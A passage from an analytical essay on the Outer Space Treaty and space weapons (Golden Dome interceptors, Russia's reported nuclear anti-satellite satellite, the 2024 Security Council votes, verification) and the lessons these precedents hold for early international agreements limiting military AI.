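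The American plan is part of Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Its interceptors would be satellites designed to ram missiles while their engines are still burning (Stein, Lewis and Lair, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, 2026). Congress provided $5.6 billion for them in July 2025. Twelve companies have passed a first round of ground tests (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026), and flight tests should begin in 2027. The programme has therefore reached funded development and gone further than any American plan for bombs in orbit.

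Space-based interceptors have the same drawback as orbital bombs, because each satellite spends most of its time far from where it is needed. The problem is worse for an interceptor, because a missile's engines burn for only three to five minutes. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates it would take 7,800 satellites to engage ten ICBMs launched almost together, or 780 for each missile. The interceptors would cost about $720 billion, or 60 per cent of the $1.2 trillion total over 20 years. The Pentagon puts the whole programme at $185 billion over ten years and says outsiders misunderstand its design, but it has refused to brief the CBO.

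McNamara's officials rejected orbital bombs partly because of costs like these, but today's officials are paying to develop interceptors anyway. They may yet give up, since Congress is reluctant to provide much more money. Still, the programme shows that an expensive and inefficient space weapon can gain powerful supporters later, which weakens the claim that nobody was ever likely to want the weapons that the treaty banned in 1967.

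China says Golden Dome violates the treaty's principle of peaceful use. Durkee thinks it would be hard to argue credibly that non-nuclear interceptors break Article IV, although she considers them a clear step beyond the military satellites that other governments have accepted. The United States can also describe the interceptors as self-defence, which the UN Charter permits.

China reportedly tested a similar weapon in October 2026. Three anonymous sources told Reuters that a satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth (*China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Nobody has said publicly whether it hit. The Pentagon says it knows of a test, but the tracking company LeoLabs found too little evidence to link the satellite's movements to it (Novelly, *China space weapons test puts spotlight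 on Trump's Golden Dome*, 2026). If the report is right, China has gone further than the United States, which is not known to have tested an interceptor prototype in orbit under Golden Dome (Trevithick, *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*, 2026).

This looks like the competition that defenders making the assurance argument would expect when no ban exists. Raju expected Golden Dome to encourage China and Russia to seek similar weapons. But China launched Shiyan-33 in March 2026, only 14 months after Trump's order, so its engineers had probably begun work before the order. China may have wanted the weapon for its own reasons, or may have been hedging against an American system discussed since the 1980s.

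Since 2008, China and Russia have proposed a treaty against placing any weapon in space. It would ban the space-based interceptors that the United States wants, but not the ground-launched anti-satellite missiles that China and Russia already have. The United States calls it "fundamentally flawed" for this reason, and because it has no means of verification. In 2025 the United States and Israel cast the only votes against the annual UN resolution on preventing an arms race in space, partly because it mentioned this draft. They had also cast the only votes against the resolution in 2005. Like the first drafts of the Seabed Treaty, the proposal would require the other side to give up more than its sponsors.

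### Pledges not to destroy satellites in tests

Governments have made more progress on limiting debris. In April 2022, five months after Russia destroyed one of its own satellites, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would stop destroying satellites in tests of ground-launched missiles. Pentagon and State Department officials discussed the decision that week in CSIS's *Tracking Developments in Counterspace Weapons*. Other governments have made the same promise, but China and Russia have not. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* describes UN talks at which some countries called for a legally binding ban, while others still disagreed about which weapons to limit and how to verify a ban.

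The American pledge is a declaratory ban, like the 1963 resolution on orbital bombs, and the United States gave up little by making it. It had already destroyed a failing satellite with a ship-launched missile in 2008, so it knew that its weapons worked. It can keep those weapons and test them against an empty point in space, much as the Air Force tested its Thor missiles with dummy warheads in the 1960s.

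The pledge would be more demanding for other countries. Russia, China and India have all destroyed satellites in tests since 2007, so it would prohibit something that governments have recently chosen to do. Most countries with satellites would benefit, because debris from the tests can hit any country's satellites. But the pledge covers only missiles launched from the ground, air or sea to destroy satellites. It would not cover an interceptor fired from orbit at a ballistic missile, the weapon that the United States is developing and China has reportedly tested.

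## Russia's reported nuclear anti-satellite weapon and the 2024 Security Council veto

The United States says that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon for destroying other satellites, which Russia denies. If the American assessment is right, Russia, a party to the Outer Space Treaty, now wants a weapon that the treaty bans from orbit. Under the lock-in argument, the ban should hold even then, so this case is the closest to a direct test of that argument, though the result is not yet known. Nobody is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit, but German journalists reported in November 2026 that Russia had one ready to launch.

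### What the United States has disclosed

On 14 February 2024 Mike Turner, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, asked President Biden to declassify information about a "serious national security threat", which turned out to be a Russian anti-satellite weapon. The White House said the weapon would violate the Outer Space Treaty, according to a summary that week in the newsletter International Intrigue, *What we know (and don't know) about Russia's anti-satellite weapon system*. But PISM's *Russia Working on New Space-Based Anti-Satellite Capabilities* (2024) pointed out that the first disclosures did not make clear whether the satellite would carry a nuclear warhead or only use nuclear power. The difference matters because Article IV of the treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit but not nuclear reactors.

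On 25 April Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said more specifically that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear device. The Defense Intelligence Agency has since made similar public assessments, most recently in October 2026. It has warned that such a weapon could cause "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites" (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*).

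Washington has published these judgements without the intelligence behind them, so outsiders cannot check them. SWP (2025), a German research institute, is nevertheless certain that a Russian programme exists, and reports that American agencies have been watching it for almost a decade. Pavel Podvig, a Russian nuclear weapons expert, is more doubtful about a launch, and told Newsweek that he did not think there was evidence of Russia "putting anything nuclear in orbit" (Cole, 2026, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*). Both could be right, since a government can develop a weapon for years without deploying it.

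### Cosmos 2553

The only hardware that outsiders can observe is Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022, weeks before it invaded Ukraine. It orbits about 2,000 km above the Earth. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the only other satellites known to be in that region were 11 dead ones.

Moscow says Cosmos 2553 tests how well equipment withstands radiation. The US government rejects this explanation because, according to SWP, it considers the radiation in that orbit very high but not high enough to justify such tests. An analyst told Breaking Defense that the orbit would suit a radar satellite for observing the Earth, but might also suit trials of how best to deploy a nuclear weapon; one satellite could do both.

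Neither SWP nor American officials consider Cosmos 2553 a live weapon. The tracking company LeoLabs saw it tumbling in 2024, and the Washington think tank CSIS concluded that it had probably stopped operating, according to NV's *Secret Russian satellite for nuclear arms likely defunct* (2025). It may have stopped because its tests were finished. But if its operators lost control of it after less than three years, that would be a bad sign for a weapon meant to stay in orbit, where nobody could repair it.

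### The satellite reportedly in storage

On 23 November 2026, the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that Russia had built a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S and had stored it near Moscow for several years. According to intelligence warnings from early November, Russia could launch it within 60 days. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) describes Sputnik-S as a suspected operational version of Cosmos 2553.

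The reports are hard to assess because they do not preserve the wording of the original warnings. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, notes that different reports say Russia "could" launch the satellite, that Western services "assume" it intends to, or that it "apparently plans" to. These are very different claims. One of the journalists attributed the information to experts in Western intelligence services but did not say whether the reporters had seen a document or only heard about it.

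Earlier statements also seem inconsistent with the weapon having been complete for years. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) described it as not yet ready for deployment. In April 2026, General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said that the Russians "are thinking about placing" it in orbit, according to Washington Examiner's *Russia planning to put nuclear weapons in space, US general warns* (2026). These accounts could all be true if Russia had built the satellite but not finished the whole system, or if the system was ready but President Putin had not decided to launch it.

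The German government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. A government spokesman, Stefan Kornelius, said Berlin took the reports very seriously (Cook 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). In June Major General Michael Traut, the head of Germany's Space Command, had spoken only of a "suspicion" that Russia might be working on the technology.

Russia rejects all of this. Putin said in 2024 that he had no intention of putting nuclear weapons in space and that Russia had developed only the kinds of space capability the United States has. His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the German reports contained so many "alleged" and "possible" claims that they were hardly worth taking seriously, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch* (2026). On 4 December Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman,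 again denied the plan and called for talks on banning weapons in space, as AiF's *Захарова назвала бездоказательными слухи о ядерном оружии РФ в космосе* (2026) reports. The ministry also said the accusation was meant to distract from American ambitions in space.

Russia can point to American weapons in space. In September 2026 the United States confirmed for the first time that it has offensive weapons there, after putting one in orbit, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Rusland afviser planer om atombevæbnet satellit i rummet* (2026). Raju had expected the Golden Dome interceptors to be the first weapons that any state openly deployed in space. But Article IV permits conventional weapons in orbit, so the American weapon, if it is conventional, would not excuse a nuclear one.

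### What would break the treaty

Russia would break the Outer Space Treaty by placing a nuclear weapon in orbit, even if the weapon never exploded. Cotterell (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*, adds that an explosion would also break the 1963 test ban. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty does not prohibit designing such a weapon, building it or storing it on the ground. So even if the German reports are entirely accurate, Russia has not yet violated that treaty. Launching Cosmos 2553 did not violate it either, provided that the satellite carried no nuclear weapon.

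Public statements often blur this distinction. According to Porteous, Sullivan said that Russia was developing the weapon "in violation of" the treaty. Keeny made the distinction more accurately in 1967, when he judged the Soviet FOBS tests legal.

Russia could also leave the treaty, but only with a year's notice. If it had given notice in early December 2026, it would still have been bound until December 2027. A launch within the period described in the intelligence warnings would therefore still violate the treaty. Russia has shown no sign of wanting to withdraw. Its embassy in Berlin said in November that Russia "strictly adheres" to the treaty.

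### The Security Council votes

The United States and Japan responded to the 2024 disclosures by asking the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban. Sixty-five countries co-sponsored their draft, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN (2024). Russia and China proposed an amendment to cover every kind of weapon, and the Council's rules required a vote on the amendment first. A text needs at least nine votes to pass, and any permanent member can veto a resolution.

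| Vote in 2024 | Sponsors | Main request | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April, amendment | Russia and China | Ban all weapons from space | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 24 April, resolution | United States and Japan | Do not develop or deploy weapons of mass destruction for use in space | 13 | 1 (Russia) | 1 (China) |
| 20 May, resolution | Russia | Keep all weapons out of space | 7 | 7 | 1 |

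Before the April vote, Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, called the American and Japanese draft "absurd and politicized", PBS reports. He accused its sponsors of using a narrow ban to "camouflage their lack of interest" in keeping all weapons out of space, according to the Arms Control Association. China had supported a wider ban covering all weapons in space, and abstained on the draft after the Council rejected that ban.

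Nebenzia's explanation is not very convincing by itself. A government that wants to ban all weapons from space can vote to ban the worst ones first, then press for a wider ban. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, asked why Russia would block the resolution if it was following the rules.

One possible answer is that the draft went beyond the treaty. According to Arab News' *Russia vetoes a UN resolution* (2024), it would have called on countries not to develop these weapons as well as not to deploy them, and to agree that compliance needed verification. The treaty does not ban development or require verification. A government with a secret programme on the ground could truthfully say it was complying with the treaty and still have a strong reason to veto the draft. But a government with no programme might also have vetoed a resolution that its rivals had written to embarrass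 it. The veto is therefore some evidence, but far from proof, that Russia wanted to protect a programme.

The 1963 resolution on orbital bombs had left the same gap, which suited Washington at the time. In May 2024 Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, also asked for more than the treaty requires. She said the United States would keep raising the matter until Russia gave "credible assurances that they have ceased these efforts", according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Rejects Second Russian Space Resolution*.

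Russia's own draft in May closely resembled its long-standing proposal for a treaty against all weapons in space, which the United States had already rejected. The draft divided the Council exactly as the amendment had. The dispute then moved to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly voted by a large majority to adopt a resolution on weapons of mass destruction in space.

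### Why the weapon might appeal now

The orbital bombs that McNamara's officials rejected were meant for targets on the ground, which missiles could hit more cheaply. Russia is accused of developing a weapon to use against satellites, which are far more numerous now than they were then. Porteous counts 24 satellites in orbit when the United States exploded Starfish Prime in 1962. Cotterell cites a European Space Agency estimate of about 15,800 working satellites today, and Cole puts more than 13,000 in low orbit.

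Conventional interceptors are poorly suited to attacking a network of thousands of satellites. Each interceptor destroys only one satellite, and the network could still work after losing a few. A nuclear explosion creates radiation that reaches satellites far from the blast. Porteous cites a Pentagon study which found that a single low-yield explosion at high altitude could disable every low-orbit satellite not specially protected against radiation, though this would take weeks or months.

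Most of the satellites at risk are commercial, and their owners have saved money by leaving out radiation protection. Shephard Media's *Why the US would struggle to overcome Russia's nuclear anti-satellite weapon* counts 5,184 American satellites, of which 4,741, or 91 per cent, are commercial. The most important military satellites, which warn of missile attacks and relay nuclear orders, can withstand much more radiation but cost over a billion dollars each.

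Russia and China would lose satellites too, but Fortune reports that both are thought to depend less than the United States on the kinds of satellite at risk. A weapon that harms everyone can still appeal to the side with less to lose, especially in a war it expects to lose anyway. George Kistiakowsky had the same imbalance in mind when he opposed American anti-satellite missiles.

Stein traces Russian interest in these weapons to nuclear strategy. He says Soviet and Russian planners expected to destroy American satellites at the start of a nuclear war so that their own missiles would remain a credible threat. Golden Dome, the American missile defence, gives them a further reason, since it might put thousands of interceptors in low orbit. But if American agencies have watched the programme for almost a decade, it began before SpaceX started launching its Starlink network in 2019 and well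 before President Trump ordered Golden Dome in 2025. These large networks may help to explain why Russia has continued, but an older motive probably came first.

Russia's reason for wanting the weapon in orbit is less obvious, because it already has nuclear missiles that could explode at the same height and can legally keep them on the ground. Secure World Foundation's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) identifies several differences. A weapon already in orbit would give less warning than a missile launch, and other governments might find it harder to tell who had attacked them or what the attacker intended. It would also threaten satellites continuously in peacetime. But an enemy might try to destroy it early in a crisis, which would put pressure on its owner to use it first.

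These advantages may matter less than they seem, because most satellites would take weeks or months to fail and an attacker would gain little by saving half an hour at the start. I think the better explanation is political. A Russian bomb constantly overhead could frighten other countries in a way that one more missile in a silo could not. The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty wanted to prevent this kind of threat.

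### Whether anyone could detect the warhead

The United States accepted a ban without inspection in 1963 partly because a few hidden bombs would not have changed the military balance. But a single hidden weapon might be enough against unprotected satellites. Officials also counted on there being few objects in orbit, and there are now tens of thousands, including debris.

The treaty lets governments ask to observe each other's launches, but Porteous notes that observation depends on voluntary agreements. In the 1960s the Pentagon considered fitting "nuclear material detectors" to Program 922, a planned system for inspecting satellites at close range. The project lost its funding during the Vietnam War and never flew.

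Porteous thinks the technical obstacles have since disappeared. One satellite can now approach another and look for the gamma rays that nuclear material gives off, or use X-rays to see inside. She suggests designing the equipment to show only whether a warhead is present, so that the inspected country could keep its other secrets. Governments would also announce satellites with nuclear power sources in advance, so that inspectors don't mistake them for weapons.

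Distance remains a serious problem because radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance. A detector one kilometre away receives a ten-thousandth of what it would at ten metres. An inspecting satellite might have to come very close, and its target could move away or treat the approach as an attack. Porteous proposes rules for safe approaches, but using them to inspect a Russian satellite would risk a confrontation unless Russia had accepted them.

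Inspecting a satellite before launch would be much easier, since inspectors could bring instruments right up to it, but it would also require the most cooperation. The Secure World Foundation and two partner organisations held talks with experts in Geneva in May 2026 and concluded that no single method would be enough. They favour combining inspections with radiation measurements, tracking data and observation of how a satellite behaves. They also recommend making the weapon less useful, for example by protecting satellites against radiation and preparing to replace them quickly.

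Cotterell quotes a further report from the same organisations, published in November, which concludes that verification is "feasible", although progress "may be incremental". The report suggests that countries test detection methods together and agree in advance how to handle disputed evidence. Cotterell proposes that the United States, Russia and China discuss verification in the talks on nuclear risk that they recently agreed to hold. None of these measures is likely to be ready in time to determine what Sputnik-S carries if Russia launches it soon.

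Politics has been the larger obstacle to verification throughout, as a study by the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, concluded in 2024 (Breaking Defense, 2024). In 1962 the United States rejected inspection because it wanted to protect its spy satellites. It now has less to hide, since it acknowledges the agency that runs them, but Russia has vetoed a draft resolution that only called for agreement on the need to verify.

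### Whether the ban still matters

Sceptics can argue that the treaty worked for as long as nobody wanted what it banned and is failing now that somebody does. If the American assessments are right, the treaty did not stop Russia from funding the weapon. It also gives other countries no way to inspect a suspicious satellite, and Russia can veto any Security Council response. On this reading, nothing prevents Russia from putting the weapon in orbit except its own judgement of whether that would serve its interests.

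If the German reports are accurate, Russia finished the weapon several years ago and has kept it in storage, which is also the best evidence that the treaty has restrained it. The treaty may be part of the reason for the delay, but so may technical faults, concern for Russian and Chinese satellites, or a wish to save the weapon for a crisis. Nobody outside the Russian government can tell these explanations apart without its documents, and the question would matter much less if Russia launched the weapon.

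Defenders can also point out that Russia has chosen to deny the programme and affirm the treaty. Denial is easy, and a government planning a surprise would also deny the programme, but a country cannot openly threaten others with a weapon it says it does not have. If the satellite's main value is political, denial removes some of that value. Leaks restore part of it by letting Russia frighten other governments without admitting anything.

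The treaty has also made it easier to organise opposition. Most governments had already promised not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, so Washington could go straight to the Security Council without first persuading them that such weapons were unacceptable. Thirteen of the 15 members supported the draft, Russia vetoed it and China abstained. We should not read too much into China's abstention, because Russia's veto was enough to block the draft. Still, Russia would find it harder to win its most important partner's support for deploying the weapon if China wanted to keep the ban. China also has its own reason to care about debris and radiation in low orbit if its networks grow to thousands of satellites as planned.

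How much this opposition matters depends on what other countries would do after a launch. In the earlier numerical example, a penalty for breaking the treaty could deter a state only if it was large relative to the weapon's value. Russia has already accepted severe sanctions over Ukraine, so more Western condemnation may add little. Pressure from China, or from countries that have stayed neutral over Ukraine, would be a new penalty. The treaty gives those governments a reason to object that doesn't require siding with the United States.

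## What the record implies for early agreements on AI

Advocates of early agreements on AI want governments to limit dangerous uses before armed forces come to depend on them. Critics doubt that governments would sign anything that held them back. The record of the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties partly supports both sides. Governments' promises about military AI have so far required them to give up very little, as did most of these treaties' weapons clauses. Advocates must also deal with armed forces and companies that already use AI and want more of it, a problem that the treaties' negotiators mostly did not face.

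### How scholars use the precedents

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) surveys attempts to restrict weapons since ancient times and offers the most direct lesson. They argue that arms control works when states find a weapon more horrible than useful, can agree on a clear line, and can see whether others keep to it. In their account, bans on taking war to new places such as the Moon and Antarctica succeeded only where weapons had little military value. They think governments might limit particular uses of military AI, but that a ban on all of it is probably infeasible because it would resemble a late-nineteenth-century promise not to industrialise.

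Scharre and Lamberth define success as restraint and count the Outer Space and Seabed treaties as successes. But they do not estimate what states would have done without the treaties, so their list may include some that were easy to keep. A treaty that restrained nobody is a poor model for an AI agreement meant to restrain states.

Early bans are easier to agree on because no officer yet depends on the weapon, but harder because nobody knows how useful it will be, and governments may refuse to give up something that could prove valuable. In 1899 governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. By 1907 aircraft looked promising, and several major powers would not renew the ban. Italy bombed Libya from an aeroplane in 1911.

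Maas, in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws his lessons from nuclear weapons instead. He argues that norms can slow a weapon's spread once institutions uphold them, and that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. He also expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to "normal accidents", the failures that complicated systems produce even when nobody makes an unusual mistake. Governments already had nuclear weapons and valued them highly, so this history resembles the situation of AI more closely than plans for Moon bases do.

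More recent papers mostly look elsewhere for precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars borrow from the bodies that oversee civil aviation, climate science and particle physics, as well as from arms control. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how eight agreements deal with termination, none of them the Antarctic, Outer Space or Seabed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, draws a comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty but notes that the older treaty contains an existing threat, while the draft aims to prevent one from ever existing. The Outer Space Treaty had much the same aim for bombs in orbit.

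*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for acting early most plainly. Wan and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues still see a possible opening for an agreement on military AI, before autonomous systems become so embedded in military doctrine that no state could accept limits on them.

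### What governments have promised so far

The table applies the tests of restraint to four commitments on military AI. It leaves out one test, whether a promise survives renewed interest in the weapon, because all four commitments are too recent to show this.

| Commitment | Stage of the activity it concerns | Programme cancelled | Opposition from major powers | Conduct since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
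| US–Chinese statement on nuclear use, 2024 | No public evidence of a programme | None known | None in public | Outsiders cannot observe it |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Deployment | None known | Russia and China did not join | Armed forces still adopting AI |
| UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, 2023 and 2024 | Deployment of some systems | None known | Russia voted against | Talks, but no agreed limits |
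| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Deployment of AI that helps choose targets; no public evidence of autonomy in major operations | None known | None in public | Too early to judge |

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had announced the same policy for its own forces in 2022, so it gave up nothing it was planning. China had not made a similar promise, as the United States, Britain and France had, so it may have conceded slightly more. But nobody has produced evidence that China meant to let a computer order a launch. The statement also leaves both countries free to use AI to detect an attack or advise a leader, who may have only minutes to question the system's output.

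However, the option they gave up was a real one. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if a surprise attack had killed its leaders. It automated much of the process but kept officers involved. A government with the same fear might one day want to remove the officers too, and there would then be something for the 2024 statement to restrain.

More than 50 governments have endorsed the US-led political declaration of 2023, under which they should test military AI carefully, review whether it is lawful, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch it off. The declaration is not legally binding and prohibits no weapon. The Pentagon already had similar rules, so the United States again gave up very little. A smaller country without such rules might have had to change more, by spending money on testing that it would otherwise have skipped.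 An early version also promised human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped this from the version that other governments endorsed.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later, by 166 to 3. The resolutions asked governments to give their views and hold consultations. A government could vote for both and continue every weapons programme it had, so the large majorities are weak evidence of what governments would give up.

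Governments came closer to a real choice in Geneva in November 2026, at a conference on the treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" as well. The conference works by consensus, so in its final text it only asked governments to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

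Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames the United States as well as Russia for weakening the text. Their resistance suggests that binding rules might have restricted something they wanted to do. But they resisted before anyone had agreed what the rules would cover, and Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. This looks more like the Joint Chiefs' general reluctance in the 1960s to give up options than like the Pentagon's defence of SOSUS, the submarine-tracking network it was already using. An objection to limits on a particular weapon would be better evidence that the rules would have restrained a real programme.

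The most recent promise is also the least formal. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. In 1963 Dean Rusk ranked a UN resolution as the lowest form of obligation, and a spoken agreement that one side describes on television ranks lower still.

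The content of Trump and Xi's agreement is also uncertain. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that advanced AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The word "major" could exempt a drone that picks its own target, which is the sort of autonomy armed forces are most likely to want soon. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, and if he is right, neither gave up anything it was competing for.

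The two governments had also agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). These measures don't limit any weapons, but if an AI system malfunctions and appears to be attacking, a quick explanation through the channel might stop the other side from retaliating.

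### Why states may sign only what costs nothing

These promises give sceptics a strong case. None is known to have stopped a programme, and the Geneva talks stalled over whether to negotiate limits at all. In the seabed talks, too, each superpower proposed to ban what it could most easily do without. This pattern should be stronger for AI, because the technology is improving quickly and a government cannot tell what it would be giving up. The promise not to put bombs in orbit was easy to keep because they remained poor weapons for years afterwards, but a promise about AI may become hard to keep within a year or two.

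An empty agreement may also do harm by taking the place of a useful one. In 1968 American arms control officials proposed emphasising the seabed partly to deflect attention from a complete ban on nuclear tests. Governments could similarly cite a promise about nuclear launches as proof that they take military AI seriously, while resisting any limit on the drones and targeting systems they are buying.

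Past agreements also give little reason to trust promises that nobody can check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and that states have notoriously violated it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member has ever done so.

The sceptics' argument is weaker as a prediction that governments will never accept limits on programmes they want. The 1963 test ban and the ABM Treaty both stopped programmes the superpowers had chosen to pursue. Governments found the promises they made from 2023 to 2026 easy to accept, so those promises do not establish what governments would accept after a disaster, or in return for a concession they badly wanted.

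### What a cheap early ban could still do

Advocates can reply that a promise may be valuable even if nobody wants to break it when it is made. Their best example is nuclear launch decisions. Few leaders would want to let a machine make these decisions, but a leader who believed that a rival had done so, and could therefore strike faster, might feel forced to follow. According to the assurance argument, a promise can reduce this kind of fear.

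The promise has to be believable, though, and the conditions that helped in 1963 are missing for AI. The United States could track objects in orbit and thought a few hidden bombs would make little difference. As Scharre and Lamberth point out, a rival could not observe the role of AI in nuclear command. Cheating is less attractive with an automatic retaliation system, because it cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. But a government that automated its forces for speed rather than deterrence would have good reason to keep the automation secret.

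The other argument is that an early promise makes it harder to change course. The Outer Space Treaty may have had this effect on Russia, which denies that it is developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit and does not defend the idea. A leader who wanted to automate nuclear launches would likewise have to explain why the 2024 statement no longer applied, or keep the change secret.

A weak promise can also be strengthened later. The declaration on orbital bombs became a treaty in a little over three years. Scharre and Lamberth find that successful agreements often build on earlier ones, and that an agreement's legal status has made little difference to whether states keep it. They think the fear that others will respond in kind matters much more. Their evidence suggests that the spoken promise of November 2026 is weak mainly because neither side can check whether the other is keeping it,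 rather than because it isn't a treaty.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers may be a better precedent for AI than the treaty rules for the Moon, because governments gave up weapons they were developing. The United States had a research programme for such lasers, which the Pentagon cancelled shortly before governments agreed the ban, and companies were advertising two such weapons for sale. But Scharre and Lamberth attribute the ban's success partly to its narrow scope, since armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Those lasers do much the same job as the banned ones.

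Wording may decide whether an early ban survives changes in technology. In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) ran an experiment in which 450 national security lawyers and other legal professionals wrote advice on whether a treaty covered a fictional new technology. He varied the treaty's wording, the novelty of the technology and whether the client wanted a permissive answer. General terms, which cover a broad category, led participants towards the same restrictive reading, while vague terms, whose limits are unclear, encouraged them to disagree.

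The distinction between general and vague terms fits the space treaty fairly well. "Nuclear weapons" is a general term, and American officials concluded in the 1960s that it would cover even a nuclear missile defence in orbit. "Peaceful" is vague, and governments have argued about its meaning ever since. "Human involvement" in military decisions is also vague. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour from a computer-generated list is involved, but may decide little. A rule that only a person may order a nuclear launch would leave less room for argument. However, Canfil's experiment measures how lawyers interpret a rule, and a government can interpret a rule correctly and still break it.

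### The difference that present demand makes

The three treaties are least useful as precedents where armed forces already rely on AI. Wan and colleagues begin with an American missile strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli attacks. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation, which found that the likely cause was out-of-date information in Maven, an AI system the Pentagon uses to find targets. However much the software was to blame, an army that chooses targets this way in a major war is well past concept studies.

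This also counts against the hope of Wan and colleagues that governments can act before AI becomes embedded in military doctrine. Governments are probably too late for systems that help choose targets, but they may still have time for uses that armed forces have not adopted, such as automatic nuclear launches.

A change to the earlier numerical example shows why demand matters. In that example, a state that trusted its rival held back, because holding back was worth 3 and deploying alone was worth only 2. Suppose instead that an AI system is so useful that having it alone is worth 5. The state will now deploy even if it is certain that its rival will not, so reassurance achieves nothing. An agreement can work only if the expected penalty for breaking it is more than 2. If the rival has an even chance of detecting a breach, the penalty itself must be above 4, because the state expects to face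 it only half the time.

A ban on AI systems that armed forces value would therefore resemble the 1963 test ban more than the Outer Space Treaty's clauses on the Moon. The test ban prohibited tests that both superpowers were conducting. They accepted it partly because they could continue testing underground, and because each thought it could detect banned tests on its own.

Some limits on AI might meet similar conditions. Scharre and Lamberth suggest restricting features that outsiders can observe. A government worried about swarms of small drones that choose their own targets could propose a ban on all small armed drones, since nobody can tell from the outside which ones are autonomous. This would make the ban easier to check, but much harder to accept because it would also cover drones that soldiers steer themselves. Governments could also agree on rules for how uncrewed ships behave near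 other vessels, which would leave each navy free to design its own software.

If Maas is right that accidents will continue, armed forces may also learn that some systems endanger their own side, as the superpowers did when Starfish Prime damaged satellites. That lesson gave both governments another reason to accept a ban on nuclear testing in space, though it did not end the testing by itself.

The comparison with the test ban has limits. Two governments carried out nearly all nuclear tests and could stop them by giving an order. Private companies develop most advanced AI, many countries can buy or copy it, and the same model can write software for a shop or plan an air strike. An agreement would need more participants, and each could lose civilian uses of AI as well as a weapon.

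### What a deeper agreement would look like

A deeper agreement would restrict something its parties were already funding. As an extreme example, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban the development of AI far more capable than humans. Because nobody knows exactly which advance would produce such a system, the treaty would also ban work that moves materially towards one, and allow potentially dangerous chips to operate only under international supervision.

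The ban on superintelligence differs from the ban on lunar bases, although both prohibit something that does not exist. Several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and are spending heavily on it, whereas no plan for a lunar base ever reached funded development. The controls on chips would take effect even sooner, since companies would have to hand over or move equipment they were using.

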